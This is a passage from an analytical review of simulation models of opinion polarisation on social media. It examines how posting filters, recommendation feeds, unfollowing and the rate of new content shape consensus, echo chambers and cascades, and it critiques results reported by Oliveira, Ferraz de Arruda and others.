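| 99.9% at −1, 0.1% at 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 50% at −0.01, 50% at 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

L-moment ratios therefore distinguish equal camps from a near-consensus, which BC does not. Like BC, they don't show how far apart the camps are.

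The values Oliveira and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with these definitions. Their runs start from approximately uniform opinions, which they place at about (0.16, 0.16) rather than (0, 0), noting that the network is finite. But with 1,000 users, chance would typically shift each ratio by only about 0.01. Runs with µ = 1 end around (0.65, 0.3), which implies a very lopsided distribution. Yet the paper describes opinions in a run with the same settings as spread around 0.

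Runs with µ = 0 end near (1, 1). Read literally, this means that almost everyone has the same opinion and the few exceptions all have higher values. The model treats positive and negative opinions alike, so in about half of these runs the exceptions should instead have lower values, and the run should end near (−1, 1).

The ratios may describe the heights of the bars in a histogram of opinions, rather than the opinions themselves. This is only a guess, because the paper's formula applies to opinions, but it would fit all three points. A uniform population gives bars of slightly uneven height. A loose consensus fills only about a sixth of the bars, which gives roughly (0.65, 0.3). If nearly all users are in one bar, the result is close to (1, 1), whichever bar it is.

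If the ratios describe opinions, a point near (1, 1) rules out two equal camps, which would be at (0, −0.25). If they describe a histogram with 100 bars, one occupied bar gives (0.98, 0.95) and two equally full bars give (0.96, 0.90), so the diagram would hardly distinguish consensus from an even split. Under either reading, the ratios support Oliveira and colleagues' more limited interpretation that opinions accumulate at a few specific values when no new content enters. An example final distribution in their preprint, taken from the extreme corner of the diagram, has one predominant opinion, close to 0, so it looks more like consensus than polarisation.

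## What the posting and receiving filters do

The recommendation control φ adjusts the feed between like-minded and diverse content in the earlier model's receiving filter, but not in the one Oliveira and colleagues use. The table compares the two filters' delivery probabilities. The earlier filter is called slow here and the other fast, because the fast filter's probability changes twice as quickly with the opinion gap.

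| Gap between author and follower | Fast, φ = 0 | Fast, φ = 3π/8 | Fast, φ = π/2 | Slow, φ = 0 | Slow, φ = π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As φ increases from 0 to π/2, the slow filter shifts from favouring like-minded friends to favouring opponents. The fast filter shifts from favouring the smallest and largest opinion gaps to favouring those in the middle of the range. At φ = 3π/8, the fast filter favours gaps around 1.25.

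Which setting of the fast filter lets more posts through depends on how users' opinions are distributed, so two conflicting descriptions of φ = π/2 can both be right. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues described it as the more permissive setting in 2024, whereas Oliveira and colleagues call it the least permissive of the three they compare. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, the filter delivers half of all posts whether φ = 0 or φ = π/2. If every user's opinion is −1 or 1, it delivers every post when φ = 0 and none when φ = π/2.

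### What the posting filters send out

The posting filter determines which items are available to a feed. The next table gives the probability that a user posts an item they have come across.

| Item | User at 0, either filter | User at 0.5, conflicting | User at 0.5, aligned | User at 1, conflicting | User at 1, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
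| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Under conflicting posting, a user at 1 posts equally from the negative and positive sides, but rarely from the middle. Items between −0.25 and 0.25 make up a quarter of new items but only 2.5% of this user's posts. A user at 0 posts mostly from the middle, with 82% of their posts between −0.5 and 0.5.

Combining the posting filter with the rule for attraction and repulsion gives the average effect of one user on another. Under conflicting posting, if the author is at a and the follower at b, each delivered new item moves the follower by an average of

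(Δ/π) sin(π(a − b))

This ignores the small corrections near the item and the ends of the scale. The follower moves towards the author if the gap is below 1 and away if it is above 1. With Δ = 0.1, attraction peaks at a gap of 0.5 and repulsion at a gap of 1.5, both at about 0.032 per post.

Followers react only to items, but conflicting posting makes them behave as if nearby authors attracted them and distant authors repelled them. The other posting rules change this. The table gives the average movement that one post by an author at 1 causes.

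| Follower's opinion | Conflicting | Aligned | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.032 | +0.043 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.030 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.032 | −0.020 | 0 |

Aligned posting lets an author attract a wider range of followers. An author with opinion 1 who never posts items with negative values attracts followers with opinions as low as about −0.30, rather than 0, and repels the rest less strongly. Indiscriminate posting, in which users post everything they come across, removes the author's influence. Every user's posts are then a random sample of all items, which on average has no effect on anyone.

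### The 2022 experiments

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested the filters systematically in the 2022 journal version of their earlier paper. They used random networks of about 1,000 users with an average of eight mutual friendships, and started with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1. Every item was new, as when µ = 1 in the later model.

The simulations combined four kinds of posting (conflicting, aligned, indiscriminate and a mixed population) with three delivery rules: the fast filter, the slow filter and uniform delivery, in which every friend receives every post. Each combination ran 50 times with rewiring and 50 times without. Networks with an average of four friends per user gave similar results.

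For the fast and slow filters, the paper reports 33 values of φ between 0 and 2π. But its example settings of 0.49, 1.47 and 2.65 are multiples of π/32, which would fit 33 evenly spaced values from 0 to π. Either range covers a full cycle of both filters, because they repeat every π.

The runs with uniform delivery show what users do when the feed has no influence. This table combines the journal's results with those in the supplement to the preprint by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues.

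| Posting | Without rewiring | With rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Two peaks | One peak |
| Aligned | One peak | One peak |
| Indiscriminate | Uniform | Uniform, with a faint trace of two peaks |
| Mixed | BC slightly below 5/9 | Uniform |

With fixed friendships, the differences in the middle column come entirely from user behaviour. Under aligned posting, extreme users post less and never send items from the other side, so while opinions are still evenly spread, items at 0 are twice as common as items at either end. This surplus of moderate content moves everyone's opinions towards 0.

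Conflicting posting starts out balanced, since evenly spread users post evenly spread items, but the balance is unstable. If slightly too many users are near the ends, they post more items from both ends and fewer from the middle, which drives others outwards too. A surplus of moderates would have the opposite effect. The limits of the scale probably favour a split, because users who would be pushed past −1 or 1 stop there and accumulate.

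Polarisation in this model does not require a biased feed. In a fixed network, conflicting posting produces two peaks in the distribution of opinions even when the feed delivers every post, though Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is crucial to promoting or mitigating polarisation.

### How a feed can split users without persuading them

Indiscriminate posting isolates the effect of the feed, because posts don't favour any particular direction. Changing φ still changes the outcome. Without rewiring, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that the fast filter typically gave one peak when φ was between 0 and π/2 and two when it was between π/2 and π. The slow filter gave one peak when φ was between π/4 and 3π/4 and two outside that range.

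This happens because users move at random, and the feed controls how often they move. Users stay longer where they receive fewer posts, so they accumulate where they receive the fewest.

For evenly spread opinions, the published formula for the fast filter implies that a user at b receives the following share of their friends' posts:

1/2 − sin(2φ)(1 + cos(πb))/(2π)

When φ = π/4, the share received is 18% for a user at 0 and 50% for users at −1 and 1. Users receive less at the centre, so they collect there. When φ = 3π/4, the share is 82% at the centre and 50% at the ends, so users collect at the ends. When φ is 0 or π/2, everyone receives 50%, and opinions should stay evenly spread. The supplement to the preprint reports uniform distributions for φ close to these two values.

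The same calculation works for the slow filter. When φ = 0, a moderate receives 82% of their friends' posts and an extreme user 50%, because a moderate has more people within a short distance. So this feed of like-minded friends polarises the population without hiding opposing arguments, since its posts contain the same random mix of opinions as any other feed's. When φ = π/2, the feed favours opponents, the shares become 18% and 50%, and opinions gather in the centre.

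The published descriptions of the model disagree on whether followers react to the item or to its author. Under indiscriminate posting, the average chance of repulsion is 25% for a user at 0 and rises to 50% for a user at either end. If followers moved towards or away from the author, attraction would therefore be more likely than repulsion almost everywhere, and opinions would converge. The simulations produced uniform distributions instead, which suggests that they used the item.

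### The same feed with different users

Conflicting posting can reverse the effect of a feed. With φ = π/4, the fast filter always delivers posts at a gap of 1.5, where conflicting authors repel their followers most, and never at a gap of 0.5, where they attract them most. This setting should therefore drive conflicting posters apart, although it gathers indiscriminate posters in the centre. With φ = 3π/4, the filter delivers the posts that attract most and blocks those that repel most, so it should bring conflicting posters together.

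Simulations support the first prediction. In 2024, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated conflicting posting with the fast filter and rewiring on directed networks of 10,000 users. Of the settings they tried, φ = 0.785 (π/4) gave the highest average BC, 0.58. The second prediction has less support, since the lowest average was at π/2 rather than 3π/4. But BC doesn't measure how tightly opinions agree, so it may not identify the strongest consensus.

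The effect of a feed on polarisation therefore depends on how users post as well as on the receiving filter. A platform that used the same receiving filter for two populations could increase polarisation in one and reduce it in the other if their users posted differently.

A split can also be temporary. With conflicting posting, the slow filter at φ = 1.473 and no rewiring, BC rose to almost 0.9 and then fell, according to the preprint's supplement. In the example run, two camps had formed after a million rounds. Users then moved from one extreme to the other until nearly everyone was on the same side. Slides by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show such a run over 15 million rounds, or about 15,000 turns per user.

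The feed probably causes this collapse. At this setting, it delivers 99% of posts between opposite extremes but only 1% between users who agree. If one camp has 60% of users and the other has 40%, about 60% of a smaller-camp member's friends are opponents, compared with about 40% for someone in the larger camp. Members of the smaller camp therefore receive about one and a half times as many posts as members of the larger camp. Each post can move a user away from their end of the scale, so the smaller camp loses members faster and the imbalance grows.

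Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also report that, with conflicting posting and no rewiring, BC jumps abruptly after slight changes in φ, but only where balance is low. BC can jump when only a few dissenters join the majority, so these jumps are weak evidence that a small change to a feed can split a population into two camps of similar size.

### What unfollowing changes

With uniform delivery, rewiring turned the two opinion peaks of conflicting posting into one, although letting users drop friends they strongly disagree with might be expected to increase division. Users can only unfollow people whose opinions are more than 1 away from their own, and under conflicting posting these are exactly the authors who, on average, repel them. Most of the remaining friends attract them, so opinions move together.

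With rewiring and uniform delivery, none of the four kinds of posting gave a bimodal result, so polarisation did require a selective feed in this part of the experiment. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found well-defined echo chambers only under indiscriminate posting, with φ close to 1.5, for both the fast and the slow filter. The network separated into communities, although the distribution of friends per user hardly changed.

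These echo chambers seem to depend on both unfollowing and the feed. With the fast filter at φ = π/2 and opinions still evenly spread, all users receive half of their friends' posts before anyone unfollows. If users then replace every friend who is more than 1 away with someone closer, those at −1, 0 and 1 still receive 50%, but the share dips on each side of the centre, to 39% at −0.5 and 0.5. With the slow filter, the corresponding shares after these replacements are 18% and 14%.

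This calculation explains how a split could begin, but not where the camps end up. As users collect in the quiet places, more of their friends agree with them. At φ = 1.47, the feed delivers only about 1% of posts between users who agree, so each camp becomes even quieter. Friends on opposite sides still receive each other's posts and keep moving until they agree or are far enough apart to unfollow each other.

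Under the other posting rules, friends whose opinions are within 1 of each other do attract each other on average, which can close the gap before the camps separate. In the experiments with rewiring, aligned posting combined with the fast filter at φ = 1.47 produced the clearest consensus. Nearly the same feed produced echo chambers among indiscriminate posters. This feed passes posts mainly between users whose opinions are about 1 apart. At that distance, an aligned author at 1 still attracts a follower at 0, whereas a conflicting author has no average effect.

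Even with rewiring, opinions could split into two peaks without forming echo chambers. This happened with indiscriminate posting and the fast filter at φ = 2.65, where the average opinion of a user's friends was similar in both camps. At that setting the feed delivers 78% of posts between users who agree. Because the posts express random opinions, they keep shifting users' opinions within their camps and sometimes across the centre. This probably prevents the stable, like-minded groups that form when the feed delivers almost no posts.

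The two faint peaks under uniform delivery are harder to explain. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that users lose touch with people who disagree with them and are drawn towards the like-minded friends who remain. But when users post indiscriminately, items from like-minded friends are no more agreeable than items from anyone else.

The cause may instead be a difference in the number of friends. Users at 0 never lose a friend because nobody is more than 1 away from them, while users near the ends often do. If extreme users have fewer friends as a result, they receive fewer posts and stay near the ends for longer.

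The echo chambers in these experiments therefore depend on the least realistic posting rule. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues interpret the rule as representing users who don't care what they post, and call it a null model, meaning a baseline without the behaviour under study. If echo chambers required such users, the echo chambers would have limited relevance to political arguments online.

The 2024 simulations weaken that restriction. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues obtained echo chambers with conflicting posting at φ = π/4, and used this as the starting point for their other experiments. The closest equivalent in the 2022 runs was conflicting posting with φ = 0.49, where BC was only slightly above 5/9 and users merely tended to have friends on their own side. The paper attributes the difference to the one-way links in the 2024 networks, but those networks were also ten times as large.

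### Two communities without unfollowing

Echo chambers can also form without rewiring if the network is already divided. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested several fixed networks, including a square grid, networks with a few very popular users and networks with two communities. BC was similar in most cases. But on the grid, where long chains of friends separate distant users, conflicting posting and the fast filter at φ = 1.473 produced weakly defined echo chambers.

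A more extreme division gave a clearer result. For the journal version, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues generated networks with two communities, in which any two users from different communities had a 0.00008 chance of being friends. With 500 users in each community, about 20 friendships would cross the divide, out of roughly 4,000 if users had eight friends on average. Users posted indiscriminately, the slow filter was set to φ = 1.47, and nobody could unfollow anyone.

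Of 50 runs with these settings, 46% ended in echo chambers and the rest in consensus. The users' rules and the feed were the same in every run, so neither can explain the different outcomes.

Chance most likely determines which side of the scale each community ends up on. Indiscriminate posts don't shift opinions in either direction on average, but the feed keeps moving users who disagree with their friends and leaves those who agree where they are. Each community can therefore settle on a shared opinion on either side. The few friendships between the two communities do little to coordinate them, because a post from one community reflects that community's opinion no more than any other post does.

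If each of the two communities chose its side by its own coin toss, they would end up on opposite sides half the time. That would give an average of 25 echo chamber outcomes in 50 runs, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The observed 46% is 23 runs, which is within one standard deviation of that average. In this experiment, the network creates the two groups and the feed allows each to settle on a side, but whether those sides differ seems to depend on chance.

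## What the rate of new content does

In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' 2022 and 2024 experiments, every item that users considered posting was new. Oliveira and colleagues also let users repost, and used the innovation probability µ to control how often users did so. They ran two experiments on how µ affects opinions. The first started with evenly spread opinions, to see whether camps formed. The second started with two extreme camps, to see whether the camps survived.

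| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,000 users linked at random | Two communities of 500 users |
| Accounts followed, on average | 10.21 | 8 |
| Starting opinions | Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 1 in one community, −1 in the other |
| Unfollowing | Yes | No |
| Posting filter | Conflicting | Conflicting or aligned |
| φ | π/2 | 0, 3π/8 or π/2 |
| µ | 0.1 or 1 | 41 values from 0.1 to 0.9 |
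| Rounds per run | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

In both experiments, opinions move in steps of 0.1 and users remember only the last item they received.

### Starting from evenly spread opinions

With µ = 1, the first experiment ended in consensus. Opinions gathered loosely around 0, and the network was statistically the same as at the start. With µ = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the users split into echo chambers, two densely connected groups with largely opposing opinions.

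Lowering µ raises the share of repeated content without reducing the total amount of content, because each round still gives one user a chance to post one item. In 100,000 rounds, the average user gets 100 chances. All 100 involve a new item when µ = 1. When µ = 0.1, about 10 do, and the other 90 involve an item the user has received.

The published comparison shows one final network for each value of µ, so it establishes that both outcomes can occur but not how often each does. A single run can be misleading. In the two-community simulations by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the same settings led to echo chambers in some runs and consensus in others.

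### Why repeated items can divide users

A simplified calculation shows how repetition could split a population. It leaves out the posting filter, the receiving filter and unfollowing, and has every user keep receiving the same item.

Suppose the item's opinion is 0.5. On average, it attracts everyone above −0.5 and pushes everyone below −0.5 towards −1. If opinions start out evenly spread, three quarters of users gather at 0.5 and the remaining quarter at −1.

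The size of the smaller group depends on how extreme the item is. If users' opinions are evenly spread, an item with opinion θ initially repels a share |θ|/2 of them, which is nobody at θ = 0, a quarter at 0.5 and almost half at 0.9. A single item therefore unites the population if it is moderate but divides it if it is extreme.

Items drawn from the whole scale don't have this effect, because their attractions and repulsions cancel out. But they only cancel reliably if there are many different items. The average opinion of 100 random items typically differs from 0 by about 0.06. If the 100 posts are instead 10 items posted 10 times each, the typical difference is about 0.18, so users are more likely to receive a lopsided selection.

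In practice, the selection would be even more uneven, because some items get far more reposts than others. In the model of Gleeson and colleagues, which has reposting but no opinions, the average item is eventually posted 1/µ times, because a fraction µ of posts are new items. As µ falls, the post counts of the most popular items grow faster than this average. For a random network like the one in the first experiment, their formula implies that items rarely get more than roughly 2/µ² posts. With µ = 0.1, the average is 10 posts, but an item could plausibly reach 200.

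A longer memory doesn't seem to remove this inequality. *The effects of network structure, competition and memory time on social spreading* (Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) models users who can look further back in their feeds and ignore posts that don't interest them. As µ approached 0, the model still produced a few very popular items and many obscure ones.

The simplified calculation does not explain the consensus at µ = 1. If attractions and repulsions cancel out, opinions should stay evenly spread instead of gathering around 0. Unfollowing probably explains the consensus. It also turned two opinion peaks into one in the 2022 experiments with conflicting posting and uniform delivery, as users unfollowed the authors who repelled them.

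The receiving filter can also explain why this consensus is loose. Combining the published formulas for φ = π/2 shows that authors pull followers' opinions towards their own most strongly when the two are about two thirds apart. As the gap narrows, the feed delivers fewer of the author's posts, about 10% at a gap of 0.2 and 2% at 0.1. Opinions therefore move closer together, but there is little pressure for them to become identical.

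With µ = 0.1, this attraction is less dependable. Most of the time, users can only pass on the last item they received or post nothing, so their posts are no longer a fresh selection from the whole scale. If an extreme item is circulating widely, users on the far side may move outwards before unfollowing can bring them together. They would then unfollow people on the other side, producing the two separate groups. This explanation fits the published result, but Oliveira and colleagues did not test it, for example by repeating the µ = 0.1 run without unfollowing.

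### Starting from two extreme camps

The second experiment starts with two communities at opposite extremes. Everyone in one has an opinion of 1, and everyone in the other has an opinion of −1. Nobody can unfollow anyone, and only about 80 of the 8,000 links (1%) join the communities. Oliveira and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of posting filter, φ and µ, for a total of 246,000.

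This experiment tests only whether an existing split survives. A supply of new content that fails to dissolve two extreme camps might still have prevented them from forming. The links are also fixed, so a supply that dissolves the camps here might not do so in a population that can rearrange its links.

The results depended on both filters:

| Posting filter | φ = 0 or 3π/8 | φ = π/2 |
|---|---|---|
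| Aligned | Widely varying BC when µ is low, mostly one peak from about µ = 0.3 | Two peaks at every µ |
| Conflicting | No comparable depolarisation as µ rises | Two peaks at every µ |

The right-hand column follows from the receiving filter. At the start, the gap between any author and follower is either 0 or 2. The delivery probability at both gaps is cos²(φ), which is 0 when φ = π/2. The feed therefore delivers no posts, even between members of the same community. Opinions change only when posts arrive, so they all stay at their starting values.

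The split at φ = π/2 therefore gives no information about the effect of new content. New items enter the simulation, and users post some of them, but no follower receives any. The system is frozen for all values of µ and under both posting filters. It would have behaved differently if the two communities had started with slightly less extreme opinions, such as −0.9 and 0.9, because the feed would then have delivered about 10% of posts sent from one community to the other.

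This also limits what we can conclude from the two experiments together, because the first uses only φ = π/2, and at that setting µ cannot affect the results of the second.

### Why the posting rule matters

Under aligned posting, a user whose opinion is 1 posts only items above 0. These posts have an average opinion of about 0.70, so they tend to make other members of the community less extreme. Those members then post more moderate items, which make the community less extreme still.

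Under conflicting posting, users also share items from the other side of the scale in order to attack them. These items push followers outwards and cancel the inward pull. For example, when a follower at 0.8 receives new items from an author at 1, each post moves the follower an average of 0.019 outwards under conflicting posting and 0.013 inwards under aligned posting.

The next table gives the average effect when everyone in a community has the same opinion and all items are new. These figures come from the published rules and leave out small corrections for followers very close to an item or to the ends of the scale.

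| Opinion shared by the community | Conflicting posting | Aligned posting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.025 towards the centre |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 towards the centre |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Aligned posting can therefore end the split without either side persuading the other. Each community moves towards the centre because of its own members' posts, and would do so even without the 80 links between the communities. This works better when users never pass on opposing content.

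The inward pull depends on a supply of different items. When µ is low, a community can settle on an item that its members keep reposting. A user whose opinion exactly matches that item doesn't move when it arrives again. Two communities stay split if they settle on items at 0.6 and −0.6, but come together if both items are near 0. This could explain why BC varied so widely between runs with low µ. With more new items, a community is less likely to settle on one, and the average inward pull has time to shift opinions.

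At the start of the experiment, aligned posters block moderate items just as much as conflicting posters do. Under either filter, a user at 1 has only a 2% chance of posting an item at 0.1. This makes it hard to attribute the conflicting posters' lasting extremity to their blocking of moderate items, as Oliveira and colleagues do. The filters initially differ only in whether users post items from the opposite side. Aligned posters become more willing to share moderate items later, once their opinions have moved.

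The feed may also help to keep conflicting posters apart when φ = 3π/8. At this setting, it delivers every post across a gap of 1.25, where conflicting posters repel their followers, and no posts across a gap of 0.25, where conflicting posters attract their followers. Under aligned posting, a community whose members all agree still receives about 15% of its own posts, enough for it to drift inwards over a million rounds.

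### Which items spread

Oliveira and colleagues also used the two-community network to study cascades. They recorded the largest cascade in each of 500 runs for every combination of five values of µ and 41 values of φ. Under both posting filters, the largest cascades were larger at lower values of µ, as the theory of Gleeson and colleagues predicts, since fewer new items compete for places in users' memory lists. Cascades were smallest around φ = π/2, where the feed delivers few posts or none.

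They then fixed µ at 0.2 and compared items with different opinions. When φ = 0, moderate items had larger cascades than extreme ones. When φ = 3π/8, conflicting posting clearly limited the spread of moderate items, while aligned posting let items from across the opinion scale spread.

Reposting magnifies the effect of the posting filter because an item has to pass it again at every user. Suppose an item moves between users at 1, each of whom has one chance to post it. The probability that it passes the filter at three users in a row is about 93% for an item at 0.9, 12.5% for an item at 0.5, and almost zero for an item at 0.1. With µ = 1, items have to pass the filter only once, so moderate items are at less of a disadvantage.

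When φ = 0, moderate items had the larger cascades under both posting filters. Users at −1 and 1 rarely post moderate items, so many conflicting posters had probably moved away from the ends of the scale. This can happen because new items have no average effect on a community that agrees, but still move its members about at random. Conflicting posting removes the steady pull towards the centre, but does not necessarily keep everyone extreme.

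These comparisons also describe exceptional items rather than typical ones. Oliveira and colleagues divided the opinion scale into 1,000 intervals and took the largest cascade in each, from 100 runs per value of φ. A type of content could have the largest single cascade without having larger cascades on average.

A cascade begins when a user posts a new item, before the feed has any effect on it, so a lower number of cascades does not mean that the feed suppressed them. The paper reports 9.37 million cascades for φ = 0, 8.90 million for φ = 3π/8 and 5.09 million for φ = π/2. In 100 runs of a million rounds with µ = 0.2, users draw about 20 million new items. Aligned posters at −1 and 1 post a quarter of these, or 5 million, while moderates post half. The low count at φ = π/2 is therefore what we would expect if nobody moved. Conflicting posters would produce about 10 million cascades at every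 value of φ, so the published counts seem to describe aligned posting only.

Oliveira and colleagues found that φ = π/2 favoured extreme items, which doesn't fit the frozen start. If the feed delivers nothing, every cascade should consist of its author alone, whatever the item's opinion. They may have counted repeated posts by the same user. A user at 1 who never receives anything keeps the same item in memory throughout the run and would post it far more often if it were extreme. This is a guess, and the published definition of cascade size, the number of users who share an item, doesn't support it.

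### How long a split lasts

Individual movements are random, so repelled users can leave −1, although the average movements in the simplified calculation with one repeated item suggest that they stay there permanently. A user at −1 who receives an item at 0.5 has a 25% chance of moving towards it. After enough such moves, the user passes −0.5, and the item then attracts them more often than it repels them. Once they reach 0.5, they stay there.

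The published rules make it possible to calculate how long this takes. The table assumes that the user receives nothing except the one item.

| Opinion of the repeated item | Share of users it initially repels | Average number of deliveries before a user at −1 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 74 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 315 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 4,600 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 590,000 |

A split caused by one moderately extreme item is temporary, but one caused by a very extreme item can outlast any of these simulations. For comparison, a user in the first experiment receives about 250 posts in 100,000 rounds if the accounts they follow post half the items they come across and the feed delivers half of those posts. An item at 0.5 could still divide the population after 100,000 rounds, but would probably have united it after a million.

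This may help to explain the runs with µ = 0, in which opinions gathered at a few values. In the example shown in the preprint by Oliveira and colleagues, most of them gathered at one value close to 0. The 100 runs with µ = 0 used the other settings of the first experiment but lasted a million rounds instead of 100,000.

Competition between items can produce such an outcome even in a model without opinions. Gleeson and colleagues simulated two memes with no innovation, each starting on 10 screens. Both spread rapidly until no screens were empty. Their shares then stayed roughly constant for a long time, until random fluctuations eliminated one meme and left the other on every screen. If the same happens in the opinion model, users' opinions gradually move towards the surviving item, and the population ends up near consensus unless the item is extreme. The filters could interrupt this process,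 because with φ = π/2 the feed delivers very little between users who almost agree.

The two camps at µ = 0.1 might therefore be temporary. The first experiment stopped after 100,000 rounds, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues observed a temporary split in their earlier model that was still visible after a million. That case isn't a direct test of the 2026 result, because it used the slow receiving filter, only new items and no unfollowing.

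There are also reasons to expect some splits to last. If two groups have stopped following each other and everyone within each group agrees, a feed with φ = π/2 delivers nothing and the split is permanent. At other values of φ between 0 and π, users who agree still receive some of each other's posts, so new items can always change their opinions, though a split might last for a very long time. When Oliveira and colleagues ran their simulations fitted to Twitter data for many more rounds, BC hardly changed.

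In other models of opinion change, polarisation can last a long time and still collapse. In *The role of voting intention in public opinion polarization* (2019), a simulated population of a million agents quickly reached a polarised state that looked stable, but eventually everyone ended up at the same extreme. The parameter that made polarisation stronger also made it last longer. *The influence of persuasion in opinion formation and polarization* (2014) describes a similar collapse. When agents talk mostly to others who share their opinion, polarisation lasts for a very long time, but a small initial advantage for one side can eventually move the whole population to that side's extreme.

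By contrast, *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models* (Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe, 2020) analyses a model in which agents attract each other when their opinions are similar and repel each other when they differ. Under the model's assumptions, the only possible final states are total consensus and total polarisation, so a split can be permanent. Whether polarisation is temporary therefore depends on the model's rules and can't be determined from a snapshot of two camps.

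### Whether new content acts as a switch

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the innovation probability µ is a "critical switch between consensus and polarization". They argue that a low µ reduces the diversity of content, which lets entrenched narratives dominate and splits the network into camps. This describes the difference between their runs at µ = 0.1 and µ = 1, but it is too general to describe the model.

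Polarisation may not consistently rise or fall as the rate of new content, µ, increases. With the settings of the first experiment, µ = 1 gives a loose consensus and µ = 0.1 gives two camps, but the example with µ = 0 has one predominant opinion. Some new content may be necessary to sustain two camps, since without it a single item can take over. This comparison is uncertain because the runs at µ = 0 were longer. Running simulations at all three values for the same number of rounds, and measuring BC, balance and the share of users in each camp, would resolve it.

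The word "switch" also implies a sudden change at some value of µ. The first experiment can't show this because it has no results between 0.1 and 1. The second experiment covers this range in detail and shows a change at about µ = 0.3, but only for an existing split under aligned posting. There is no reason to assume that camps would form below the same value at which they dissolve.

A high µ does not guarantee consensus either. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2024) obtained echo chambers when all items were new, posting was conflicting and φ = π/4. In this model, scarce new content can cause polarisation, but so can a feed that favours certain opinion gaps, even when new content is plentiful.

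Oliveira and colleagues suggest that platforms might reduce polarisation by increasing the diversity of content or changing the incentives to repost. The model can't separate the effects of these two measures, because raising µ adds new items and removes reposts at the same time. In the second experiment, the extra content reduced polarisation only when users didn't repost opposing items to attack them. If that result held on a real platform, the amount of new content people saw would matter less than what they did with content they disliked.

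## Feeds that give extra reach to new posts, viral posts or chosen accounts

A larger µ gives users more new items to post, but a platform can also make its feed favour recent posts, posts that many people have liked, or all posts from certain accounts. Simulations of these feeds produce very different results, partly because the models make different assumptions about how people react to posts.

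### New posts

The feed in Oliveira and colleagues' model does not favour new items. Its receiving filter ignores an item's age. The memory list puts the latest arrival first, but an old item that arrives again returns to the top.

Raising µ therefore only approximates promoting new posts. Suppose 10% of posts are new (µ = 0.1) and a feed delivers all of them but only 20% of reposts. New items then make up 36% of deliveries. Raising µ to 0.36 under the ordinary filter would give new items about the same share of deliveries, but they would still have to pass the filter. With the boost, new items would cross opinion gaps that the filter normally blocks, but they would lose this advantage once someone reposted them.

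The distinction matters most when two camps start at −1 and 1 and φ = π/2, because the feed then delivers nothing at any value of µ and opinions freeze. A feed that delivered every new item would end the freeze. Under aligned posting, each camp would receive its own members' more moderate posts and should drift towards the centre. Oliveira and colleagues did not simulate such a feed.

Perra and Rocha varied the order of posts in a 2019 model, described in *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021). Their users hold one of two opinions and read only the first few posts in a queue. The feed orders the queue newest first, oldest first, randomly or by similarity to the user's views, or nudges it towards one opinion. Davidson and Ye (2025) report in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* that when both opinions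 were equally common at the start, only the nudging feed changed the balance, quickly moving users to the favoured side. Putting new posts first therefore seems to matter little if new and old posts express the same mix of opinions.

### Popular posts

Davidson and Ye's own model adds a reward for popularity. It has 500 users with opinions from −1 to 1, and a fixed set of stances evenly spaced over the same scale. Each stance represents all content with that opinion, so the content never runs out. At each of 1,000 steps, the feed shows each user one item. The user watches some fraction of it and may like or dislike it.

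The fraction watched, w, is

1 / (1 + e^(−5 × user's opinion × item's opinion))

and the user's next opinion is

0.9 × [w × item's opinion + (1 − w) × current opinion] + 0.1 × starting opinion

Suppose a user's starting and current opinions are both 0.4. They watch 83% of an item at 0.8 and move to 0.70. They watch only 17% of an item at −0.8 but still move towards it, to 0.22, because users in this model never move away from an item's opinion. The user would watch 69% of an item that matched their own opinion exactly, which is less than they watch of the item at 0.8. A feed that favours items users watch more of therefore tends to pull them towards more extreme opinions.

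The feed gives each stance a score for each user:

(1 − v) × personal score + v × share of recent likes

The personal score combines how often the user has liked a stance with how much of it they have watched. The share of recent likes covers all users and, in most experiments, the last five steps. The virality weight, v, sets how much this share matters. The feed then picks a stance at random, favouring those with higher scores, and a separate selectivity setting controls how strongly.

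Davidson and Ye ran each combination of settings 50 times, starting with opinions either concentrated around 0 or forming two peaks. They measured dispersion (twice the average distance from the mean opinion) and radicalisation (the average squared opinion) instead of BC.

With 11 stances, both measures rose when the virality weight was below 0.5, especially from the neutral start, and fell sharply when it was above 0.5. A low weight lets the feed reinforce each user's existing leaning, while a high weight tends to make it show everyone the same item, usually one with a stance at or near 0.

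The change can also happen suddenly within a run. In one run with 21 stances and a virality weight of 0.5, users received a wide mix of items for about 800 steps. Then an item with a stance of 0.1 went viral, the feed showed it to everyone, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. In another run, with higher selectivity, the feed kept giving users their personal favourites, no item went viral, and more users moved towards the extremes.

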